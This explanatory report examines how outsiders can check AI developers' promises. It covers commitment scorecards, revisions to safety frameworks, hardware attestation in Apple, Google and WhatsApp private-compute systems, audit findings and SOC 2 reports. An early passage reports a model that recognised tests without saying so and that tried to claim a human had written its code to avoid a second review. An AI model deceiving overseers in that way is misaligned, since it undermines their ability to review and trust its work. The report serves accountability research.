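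Outsiders can test some of the consequences by giving the finished model tasks with tempting shortcuts and comparing what it does with any reasoning they can see, though many services show users only a summary of that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent testing for several kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But a tester who finds that the model took a shortcut without mentioning it can't tell whether a misplaced penalty caused this or whether the model would have done it anyway. Finding out would require the training records and probably a second training run without the penalty.

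A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words. The company looked for this awareness in the model's internal activity, which ordinary customers can't do because they have access only to its answers.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that card itself, though outside groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. Some of the most revealing evidence came from Anthropic's own use of the model, including an incident in which it tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. On June 25, Anthropic changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match a later part of the card. Readers could see the correction but had no measurements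 of their own to judge which description was right. A developer that left an incident or a training error out of its card would run little risk of exposure unless an employee spoke up or a regulator with the power to punish false statements obtained the records.

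## How often commitments are kept: scorecards and surveys

Several groups of researchers have judged many companies, or many documents, by the same rules to try to get a better idea of how common such failures are, which individual cases can't show.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI that the White House had negotiated, including on safety testing, watermarks and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for answers only in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not in leaks or news reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

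The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple signed in July 2024, at least ten months after the others.

Companies scored worst on securing their model weights. They were scored on whether they kept the weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results section, because Palantir got no points in the first calculation and full marks in the second. In the lower calculation, 11 of the 16 companies, including Palantir, got no points.

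A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without saying so, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the zeros for weight security are even less informative. Meta got one, but it had fewer secrets to protect because it lets anyone download the weights of its main models, and other signatories hardly develop models at all.

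Watermarking had the best average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images automatically got full marks. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

High scores have a similar problem. Anthropic got its point for an insider threat programme because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that one existed. The researchers could not check whether the programme had ever caught anyone. Anthropic would presumably have kept the point in May 2025, when it exempted the employees closest to the weights from its security standard, because the point depended only on whether a programme existed.

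### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is presented as a measure of disclosure, not of whether companies keep their promises. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer makes public, from its training data to its rules for users. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Two members of the research team scored each answer and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

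The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presented the fall as a decline in transparency, but noted that the criteria had changed.

Of the index's 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers had also changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024 companies filled in their own reports, often disclosing things for the first time, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 only seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers wrote the other six, which scored about half as much as the companies' own. The index has therefore risen and fallen partly with how much companies helped.

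The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 provide better evidence of a decline, because seven of them scored lower in the second year. Meta fell from 60 to 31, although it prepared its own report both times. Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because it had stopped submitting a report. Some companies also withheld facts they had previously published. For instance, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. This makes OpenAI less transparent, but it had not necessarily promised to keep publishing the information.

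### Silence and broken promises

The two studies reached very different results on weight security. Wang and colleagues found some public evidence of it at five of 16 companies, counting Palantir as zero. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed measures to prevent theft of their weights. The samples and questions differ, but Wan and colleagues explain the improvement more simply, saying that the index had led some companies to disclose more, which can raise a company's score even if its security hasn't changed.

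A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let k be the share of a commitment's requirements that companies meet, and d the share of those for which they publish evidence. If everything they publish is true, the score is:

s = k × d

For weight security, s was about 17%. Companies met about 17% of the requirements if they published evidence for everything they did, and about 67% if they published evidence for a quarter of it. The true figure could be as high as 100%, or below 17% if some of the documents were inaccurate.

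For most subjects, researchers can reasonably press companies to disclose more. A company that tests its models for bias has little reason to hide the fact, so silence is at least mildly suspicious. But developers have good reason to keep secret how they protect their model weights, and a careful company might say less than a careless one. A higher disclosure score therefore doesn't always indicate better security.

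But the need for secrecy doesn't justify saying nothing. At least one company publicly answered each question about weight security in the White House study, and Wan and colleagues thought the level of detail they asked for would weaken security little or not at all. Google and Anthropic seem to have agreed, since both disclosed enough about theft prevention to get the point in the index, though Google cited security risks when it refused to answer some other questions. Still, a statement like "We restrict access to the weights" is safe to publish because it reveals so little, which limits what outsiders can learn from such a disclosure.

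The Stanford privacy study deals better with practices that companies' documents don't mention. King and colleagues recorded each practice as "Yes", "No" or "Not Specified", and also used the last category for ambiguous wording. They did not give the companies a total score. One team member coded each document and another reviewed the work.

Their table of training data covers eight possible sources, such as uploaded images and users' feedback, at each of the six companies. Of the 48 entries, 23 are "Yes", three are "No" and 22 are "Not Specified". A yes-or-no scorecard would have had to count each of those 22 as one or the other. Even the finding that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default required a judgement, because Amazon's written policies did not mention the practice. The researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot that said the company might use conversations to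 improve its AI models.

The study describes policies in May 2025 and, apart from Anthropic's change of default, does not follow them over time. It is also not fully independent of the two scorecards, because Kevin Klyman co-wrote all three. The White House study took its method from the index.

Some commitments can be checked directly because the company promised to publish something. In connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not done so. That means 40% broke the commitment, but the figure covers only one easily checked promise and doesn't show whether the other 12 companies follow their frameworks.

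### Measuring change over time

A scorecard from a single year can't show that a company's policy has weakened, because it may always have been weak. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure change. It compared 12 pairs of consecutive safety frameworks from seven developers and recorded whether each commitment in the older version had been kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated in the newer one. "Relocated" means that the commitment survived only in another document or among non-binding recommendations. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, when it applied or how firmly it bound the developer.

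| Developer | Revisions compared | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Anthropic accounts for a large share, partly because its policies contained so many commitments, but the figure stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out.

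The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. Including those, developers strengthened or added about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230. A new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for losing a promise to pause, so these similar totals don't mean that the frameworks stayed roughly level. Developers weakened, relocated or removed 43% of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, so the 75% doesn't mean that the frameworks lost three-quarters of their content either.

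Even 43% is probably too high for a typical revision. Zhu left five of Anthropic's revisions out of the comparison because the company had published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. Zhu checked one of these and found only five material changes in a document with 61 commitments. The excluded revisions also include the May 2025 revision that exempted insiders. Zhu treats every change in a redline as disclosed, which is fair for the text itself, but Anthropic called the May 2025 revision "minor", and publishing a redline doesn't correct a misleading description.

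Where developers had published some account of their changes, 64% of the material changes could not be clearly identified from it. In about half of these cases, the account mentioned the general subject without explaining what had changed, and in the rest it omitted the subject too. Changes that weakened commitments were more often hard to identify (70%) than changes that strengthened them (52%). Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. It later replaced this with "historical rates" and no number, while it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of its revisions. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, two of them with material changes.

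No second person checked the coding. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. Two other versions of Claude then recoded a sample of 50 commitments. Their coding largely matched Zhu's on whether and how a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the company had properly announced the change. The finding about direction is therefore more reliable than the figure for undisclosed changes. The study covers only the developers' written rules, not their actual security.

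It is uncertain even whether changes to AI providers' privacy policies have helped or hurt users overall. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 74 versions of these policies and found 3,463 edits to individual sentences up to August 2025. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by subject but did not judge whether each one helped or hurt users. There are examples of both. Mistral, a French developer, replaced "best practices" with "good practices" in describing how it filtered personal information out of its data, while OpenAI added clearer explanations and more user controls after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT.

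### What a true rate would require

Together, these studies give reasonable evidence that developers weakened more of their existing safety commitments than they strengthened between 2023 and mid-2026, and some evidence that large developers disclosed less about their models in 2025 than in 2024. None of them can show how often companies break a promise without changing its wording, as Uber did with its monitoring, or how often they replace a technical guarantee with a promise about access controls.

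To find out how often companies change such claims, researchers would have to choose the claims before knowing what became of them. They could record the exact words of every specific assurance, such as "we delete your chats within 30 days", that a fixed group of companies made on a certain date. They would then check each one every few months for several years and note whether the company had kept it, corrected it, withdrawn it or added an exception. The count would include claims that never changed.

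Suppose the list began with 200 claims and companies had corrected, withdrawn or narrowed 40 of them after five years. The rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about five and a half percentage points. In practice the margin would be wider, because one company often changes several claims at once. Researchers would also need a rule for discontinued products, since a company that closes a service hasn't necessarily broken a commitment.

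Zhu's published archive of the safety frameworks could be a starting point for a list of claims about customer data or model weights, but nobody appears to have built one. The list would need a separate column for evidence of what the companies did, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. For weight security, most entries in that column would probably be "unknown" for years.

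## Hardware attestation and public logs

Outsiders know little about whether companies keep these commitments, partly because the companies carry them out on their own servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which in 2024 introduced the company's system for running AI models, points out that researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to log certain data, and the provider often can't enforce it. A software update may accidentally start recording the data, or an engineer who logs in to fix an outage may copy some of it.

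Hardware attestation is a partial solution. A chip in the server signs a statement identifying the software the server started, and the customer's device checks that statement against a public log before sending anything. If the software has no function for saving a prompt or showing it to an administrator, the provider can't add one without changing the software, which the customer's device can detect.

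### How a device checks a server

The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor encrypts the memory this area uses, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data. Some NVIDIA chips extend this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models.

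Suppose a provider wants to show that its server deletes every prompt after answering it.

1. The provider builds the software into a single file F, called an image, and calculates its hash, m = H(F). Changing even one character of F would produce a completely different hash.
2. It publishes m in a transparency log, a public, append-only record that lets anyone see which software versions the provider has approved.
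3. When the server starts, the processor calculates the hash of the software it loads. The software also creates a pair of keys: a public key K, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key that never leaves the TEE. The chip then signs a statement containing m and a hash of K. This is remote attestation.
4. The user's device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that m is in the log and that K matches the statement. Only then does it encrypt the prompt with K and send it.

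The statement must include K because an attacker could otherwise forward a genuine server's statement with a different key and read whatever the device sent. *OpenPcc* (2026), an academic design for such a system, prevents this by having the chip sign H(r, K), where r is a random number chosen for that check. The device repeats the calculation with the key it received and stops if the results differ. The random number also prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement.

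Many transparency logs arrange their entries in a tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a log of a million. If the provider altered or removed an old entry, the top hash would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier one could notice. The provider might still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare their copies.

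The log makes it hard for a provider to secretly give one customer different software. The provider must either publish the special version's hash or run a version that the customer's device will reject.

### Why a hash is not enough

A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. If a provider publishes only hashes, outsiders can confirm that its servers run an approved version but cannot tell whether that version saves users' prompts.

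To find out, they need at least the binary, the file of instructions that the machine runs. Specialists can analyse a binary, but this is slow, and they may miss a well-hidden backdoor. Source code is much easier to read, but a provider could publish harmless source code and run something else. Reproducible builds solve this problem. The provider publishes its source code and exact build instructions, so that anyone who follows them gets the same file, bit for bit. If the hash of that file equals m, the published source code is what the server runs. Making builds reproducible is difficult because ordinary build tools often insert dates or file paths that differ between computers.

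Apple promises to publish the software image of every production version of Private Cloud Compute, along with part of the security-critical source code. As *OpenPcc* notes, outsiders can therefore inspect the running software but can't rebuild it. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the image, so customers may for a time rely on software that no outsider has examined.

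### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). For example, an iPhone might use PCC to summarise a long email thread if the task needs a larger model.

The phone combines the prompt, the name of the model and some settings into a request. It attaches a single-use credential that shows the request comes from a valid device without showing which one. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, suggests a few servers that are likely to be free, but it has no information that identifies the user. The phone checks those servers' certificates and signed software hashes against the log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers have the key to decrypt it.

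One of the servers decrypts the emails, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Any data left on the server's disk by mistake would become unreadable at the next restart, because the server encrypts the disk with a random key that it doesn't keep.

Apple's design also limits what administrators can access. PCC servers have no remote shell (the tool engineers normally use to log in to a distant machine), no debugging mode and no general logging system. Staff receive only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance, and the design allows no exception for emergencies. Apple has tried to remove the kind of access that employees at Ring and Uber could misuse. This presumably makes server failures harder for its engineers to diagnose.

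Physical access is harder to rule out. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and checks the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. It also tries to stop attackers from targeting particular users. If an attacker controlled one server in 10,000 and each phone encrypted its requests for ten servers, the attacker could decrypt about one request in 1,000 but couldn't direct a particular person's requests to the compromised machine.

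The accounting firm EY examined Apple's controls over how it prepares the servers, and EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concluded that they were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The examination did not cover the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or physical security in the space Apple rents from three data centre companies. EY wrote the report for Apple, its enrolled security researchers and its business customers, and states at the front that no one else, which includes ordinary iPhone owners, may rely on it.

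### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple began running some PCC requests on Google's servers, having previously used only its own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, now use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ (2026) calls this an expansion rather than a migration, since Apple's own servers are still running, and notes that the companies have not said which Google regions are involved.

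The hardware and the operator changed for at least part of the service, but Apple says its requirements stayed the same. It still promises that the servers keep no user data, that staff have no privileged access and that outsiders can verify the software. It has also added a public record of all the Google hardware that belongs to PCC. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the protected area, so that outsiders can inspect that too.

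However, Apple wrote that the new servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview period that summer. Apple disclosed this exception to the guarantee in advance and described it as temporary. It did not say which protections were missing at the start, and it does not appear to have announced that the set is complete. It promised an updated security guide for later in 2026.

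The new arrangement may offer better protection against a dishonest or compromised manufacturer. *OpenPcc* criticises the original system because Apple made the chips, wrote the software, ran the servers and certified that all of it was genuine. On Google's servers, Apple requires hardware from at least two independent companies to attest to any component that could leak user data, so no single manufacturer should be able to pass off a false component as genuine. Apple still decides which software its customers' devices trust, though.

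### Google, WhatsApp and OpenPCC

Google's system, Private AI Compute, is much harder to inspect. Google introduced it in November 2025. It runs models on Google's specialised AI chips, and the surrounding servers run in AMD trusted execution environments (TEEs). For the version its outside auditors reviewed, Google published hashes of the software in a public ledger but not the software itself. Pixel owners can see in their settings when their phone has used the service, but not what the server did with the request. *OpenPcc* reported in June 2026 that no binaries were available.

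An iPhone checks the signed statements of Apple's servers itself, whereas the owner of a phone connecting to Google's system relies on Google to check Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), describes how the phone encrypts its data for a key held in Google's internal key store. The store lets a server use the key only if Borg Prime, the program that manages tasks across Google's network, has approved the server's attestation. According to Google's technical brief, the company compares the attestations with "internal reference values".

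Google promised the auditors that future versions of Private AI Compute would let experts inspect the attestation evidence and the binaries. Until then, the system offers a technical guarantee against individual employees, but its protection against the company itself is closer to a promise about access controls. Anderson and colleagues concluded that outsiders could see user data only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". That should reassure customers who worry about a curious engineer, but not those who worry about a change of management.

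WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, summarises unread messages and suggests replies. WhatsApp messages were already end-to-end encrypted, so sending them to an ordinary AI server would have broken an existing guarantee. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that nobody outside a conversation can read the messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". The system uses trusted execution environments from AMD and NVIDIA, so Meta does not make the hardware used to attest its software. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* also describes in-app reports where users can read about the processing.

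Two projects with almost the same name have tried to make this kind of system available to everyone. Confident Security, founded by engineers who had worked at Apple and Databricks, released OpenPCC in November 2025 (Axios, *New open-source wrapper keeps AI data private*, 2025). Its code is public, and anyone can run it on their own machines, according to Confident Security's *OpenPCC*. The standard is also meant to hide details such as request timing and payment method, which could identify someone even if nobody read the prompt, according to a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's site. The academic *OpenPcc*, apparently a separate project, is a prototype that runs on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. TikTok has also published the code for a system of this kind, according to *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026).

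| System | What outsiders can inspect | Can they rebuild the software? | Who vouches for the hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Images of production software, part of the source code, a simulated server for research | No | Apple, or several companies on Google's servers |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Hashes of the software, some open-source components, an audit summary | No | Google for the AI chips, AMD for other servers |
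| WhatsApp's Private Processing | A technical white paper, log proofs for software images, two audit reports | Not fully, as of April 2026 | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Confident Security's OpenPCC | All the code and a white paper | The code is public, but each operator must show which version it runs | The makers of the operator's hardware |
| The *OpenPcc* prototype | Source code | Yes, according to the paper | Intel and NVIDIA |

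In *OpenPcc*'s own comparison, only *OpenPcc* gets full marks on all seven criteria. This is to be expected, because the researchers chose criteria that their prototype was designed to meet. They also give Google full marks for separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, but in the text they criticise Google for combining the two, and the auditors' description supports that criticism.

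### Approved software can still be unsafe

Attestation can confirm that a server runs the approved program, but not that the program is harmless. In 2026 a researcher at Sentry, a software company, found a flaw in the program that starts up PCC servers. It could let an attacker write files with full administrative rights and send some of a server's data to an outside machine, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw was in software that Apple had approved, so a phone would not have rejected the server because of it. Apple describes the flaw more mildly in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), writing that an attacker with a privileged position on the network "may be able to leak sensitive information". Nobody has reported that an attacker used the flaw against customers.

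This case is also good evidence for publishing the software. The researcher found the flaw in the simulated server that Apple provides for such research, and Apple fixed it and paid $150,000. Outsiders could not have looked for the flaw under Google's 2025 arrangement, which gave them only a hash.

A second kind of failure is worse, because it makes the attestation misleading. Before launching WhatsApp's system, Meta paid two companies to examine it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them serious, from 12 weeks of work. Some of the eight let an attacker break the privacy guarantee while the attestation still appeared valid. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of them.

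- The server loaded some settings after the chip had calculated the hash. A malicious Meta employee could have used them to run extra code that recorded messages.
- The hash did not cover the tables that describe a server's hardware to its operating system. Whoever controlled the machine could have used false tables to read protected memory.
- WhatsApp trusted the processor's own report of which security updates it had. A compromised processor with outdated software could have given a false answer.
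- The signed statement had no random number or timestamp. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its statement indefinitely to impersonate a genuine server.

Meta fixed all four problems. It resolved 16 of the 28 findings completely and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. But builds were still not fully reproducible when Trail of Bits published its account in April 2026. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers get "hundreds of details right". Its findings suggest that an unaudited system would probably have some of those details wrong, since Meta made mistakes despite its considerable resources.

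NCC Group, a British security company, separately spent 115 person-days auditing WhatsApp's system. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC found strong privacy protection but warned about the system's dependence on other components. The audit's scope included the log proofs, the GPU settings and the instructions given to the model (NCC Group, 2025). heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the two audits, 21 from NCC and 28 from Trail of Bits. That total overstates the system's weaknesses, because 12 of Trail of Bits' findings were informational and the two audits' findings may overlap.

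NCC's review of Google's system took 100 person-days and produced milder results. The most notable problems were an attack that could identify users from the timing of their requests, ways to overload parts of the service, and a weakness in the communication protocol. Anderson and colleagues rated the last two low-risk and thought the timing attack would be hard to carry out. Google said that it was fixing the overload problems and that the large number of simultaneous users made the timing attack difficult. These results don't show that Google's system is safer than WhatsApp's, because the auditors were given different tasks. NCC's review excluded the AMD-based platform underneath the protected servers, while two of Trail of Bits' serious findings concerned how WhatsApp's software connects to that kind of platform.

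### Attacks on the chips

Attestation also requires customers to trust the chip makers. If a manufacturer builds in a secret way to read protected memory, or loses control of the keys that certify its chips, a false attestation can look exactly like a true one. Anderson and colleagues regard this trust as unavoidable for now, because the hardware that runs the model must process readable data, and its designers could add a hidden channel.

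Some mathematical methods would avoid this, but they are too slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. One system cited in *OpenPcc* produces about 0.2 tokens per second this way, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 minutes. Splitting the work between several companies, so that none of them sees the whole prompt, also adds too much overhead for large models.

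Hardware attestation still requires customers to trust the chip maker. The usual reply to this objection is that they are better off trusting Intel or AMD than the AI provider, because the chip maker has no particular interest in their conversations and sells the same chip to thousands of others. This is reasonable for WhatsApp, but it doesn't apply when the provider also makes the chip, as with Google's AI chips and Apple's original system. Requiring two manufacturers to vouch for a server, as Apple now does for some components, answers the objection more fully.

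Chips from honest manufacturers can also have flaws. In 2025, researchers defeated protections in Intel, AMD and NVIDIA systems by physically attacking the connection between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. These attacks can expose the data inside a TEE or the keys that prove a server is genuine. With those keys, an attacker can make a fake server pass the customer's check. The attacks require physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals on the internet but not the provider or the company that runs its data centre, the parties that attestation is supposed to restrain.

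Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets indirectly, for example from how long a calculation takes, don't always require physical access. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (November 2026) reported three such flaws in AMD processors, which could leak data between programs in the same virtual machine (a simulated computer on a shared server). The report doesn't say the flaws break TEEs, but it shows that researchers still find new leaks in recent processors. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have extracted encryption keys from TEEs with older AMD software.

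Providers can respond to these attacks by installing updates and refusing to trust servers that lack them. WhatsApp now checks a server's update level against data signed by AMD. Because of the physical attacks, Meta has restricted which processors its system trusts. Apple says that on Google's servers it does not rely on TEEs alone to stop side-channel attacks, and that outsiders must also be able to inspect the software around them. *OpenPcc* is less strict. It leaves defending against side-channel attacks to the manufacturers, and its prototype accepts processors whose security status is "OutOfDate". That may be acceptable in a research prototype, but a company that copied the setting would ignore one of the main lessons of the WhatsApp audit.

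### Speed and scale

The best public measurements come from *OpenPcc*, which ran a small model with 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. It compared this setup with a similar service on the same hardware with the protections turned off, varying the prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

Protection lengthened the wait for the first token by a median of 6.73%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single short prompt, which the model processed so quickly that the fixed security delay made up more of the wait. Later tokens arrived a median of 3.78% more slowly, and most users wouldn't notice either delay.

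The full hardware check is slow, at about 2,032 milliseconds, but many requests can share one check. If N requests share it, the cost per request in milliseconds is:

t = 2,032 / N + 1.53

The device's own verification takes 1.53 milliseconds. When 100 requests share a check, t is about 22 milliseconds, and with 1,000 it is less than 4. Sharing a check for longer reduces the time per request, but the device may then rely on older evidence about the server.

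These figures can't simply be applied to the largest models. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters would take up 1.2 terabytes. The GPU in the test had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 15 of them. The data passing between the GPUs would also need protection, which the test did not measure.

Still, a model of that size seems to be running under this kind of protection already. The Next Web reported that Apple's new version of Siri uses a custom 1.2-trillion-parameter model, based on Google's Gemini, on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips in Google's data centres. Apple says that its most demanding tasks there run inside PCC. Neither company has announced how much the protection costs or how much it slows the model, but Apple evidently considers both acceptable for a service with a very large number of users. Large models can therefore be served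 this way, but it is unclear whether other developers will accept the expense, any loss of speed and the loss of access. *OpenPcc* notes that Anthropic has published only a high-level design for such a service.

### What AI developers could prove

Attestation is most useful for claims about customer data. A developer that promises zero retention could publish software with no function for storing prompts and let customers' devices reject servers running anything else. The same method could apply to the monitoring software in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing or Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on such mechanisms, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they give "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

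A court or government could still order a company to install software that stores conversations. The new version's hash would have to appear in the log, so the company could not make the change in complete secrecy. But until outsiders could inspect the binary, they would know only that the software had changed, and companies update their software often enough that one more entry might not attract attention.

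The guarantee covers only the software running inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). If the model searches the web, the search terms must leave the TEE. A copy of the conversation on the customer's own phone or company server is also outside it. Readers of the claim "not even we can see your data" should therefore check which parts of the product it covers.

Attestation can also help show which model is running. A provider can include the weights in what the chip measures, and PCC already protects its models against alteration in the same way as its code. An independent evaluator could test a model, publish the hash of its weights and the surrounding software, and let customers check that they are getting the same version. Statistical tests can only estimate this from a model's answers, and they have trouble detecting rare substitutions. A matching hash would also rule out the developer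 having given the evaluator a better version than everyone else.

Hardware attestation would not by itself have revealed the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had built them into the software from the beginning, evaluators and customers would have seen the same hash and received the same weakened answers. Someone would have had to inspect the software to find the limits, and few developers are likely to publish the weights and filters of their best models. A signed statement about a running server also cannot establish how the developer trained the model.

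Developers have begun to use the technique for testing. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations of Gemini in a protected environment on Google's cloud, where the outside evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the questions. This addresses the problem that led the ARC Prize Foundation to refuse to run its secret puzzles on Fable 5. Evaluators still have to trust the cloud's operator, which here is also Google, so they have to trust Google more than they would if another company hosted the test.

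Attestation can protect a particular copy of a model's weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a system in which the developer encrypts the weights before sending them to someone else's data centre. The developer's key server releases the key only after the receiving TEE has proved that it is genuine and runs approved software. The weights are then readable only inside that protected area, so neither a thief who copied the disk nor an administrator at the data centre would get anything useful.

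Attestation can't show that no other copy of a model's weights exists. A researcher could still copy them from a development machine outside the protected servers. To narrow this gap, a developer would have to train, store and study the model only on attested machines, and outsiders would still have to trust that the developer's list of machines was complete.

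## Audits, contracts and law

No chip can prove that an engineer has never copied a model's weights, or that reviewers read only the conversations they are allowed to read. Customers therefore depend on the developer having good reasons to keep such promises, such as expecting to lose more than it would gain by breaking them.

### When breaking a promise pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, breaking a promise pays when:

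G > p × L

G is what the firm gains by breaking the promise, p is the probability that someone finds out, and L is what the firm then loses in fines, damages and departing customers.

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor its staff's access to customers' conversations, and could save $3 million a year by closing the monitoring team. If the chance of discovery is 1% and discovery would cost $20 million, the expected loss is only $200,000. Tripling the cost of discovery to $60 million raises the expected loss to $600,000, so the developer would still gain $2.4 million. The cost would have to exceed $300 million to deter it. But if the chance of discovery rises to 20%, the original $20 million is enough, because the expected loss is then $4 million.

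Larger penalties are a limited substitute for a higher chance of discovery, although in theory doubling either has the same effect. Laws cap fines, and a court is unlikely to ruin a company over a lapse in monitoring. A larger fine also gives a firm that has already broken its promise more reason to hide the fact, as Uber hid its 2016 breach.

Few managers do this calculation, and the failures at Ring and Uber look more like neglect. But neglect also saves money and effort, and managers are more likely to maintain a control if they expect someone else to check it.

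### What a SOC 2 report tests

Business customers most often rely on a SOC 2 report, which Anthropic and OpenAI both offer. For this report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year, which makes it much more useful.

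The company describes its own system and the controls it uses to meet the standard's criteria. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are adequate. For example, a company might write that a manager approves every grant of access to customer data. The auditor takes a sample, perhaps 25 of the year's 400 grants, and looks for the approvals. If eight of the 400 grants had no approval, the sample would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time.

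Auditors may never test a control that the company leaves out of its description. If a developer's description omits the rule that reviewers can't export conversations, the audit report is no evidence that the rule works. A report on a developer's commercial service may also exclude the research machines on which its staff handle model weights.

The company chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Auditors have licences and reputations to protect, but there is good evidence from another field that this arrangement affects what they report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some factories' pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the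 pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

SOC 2 reports are not public, and customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read one. They should check the report's dates, the systems and suppliers it excludes, and any failed tests, because a company can get a favourable overall opinion despite several failures. Other people may get only a SOC 3 report, such as EY's on Apple, which gives the auditor's opinion but not the individual tests or their results.

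### Audits with deeper access

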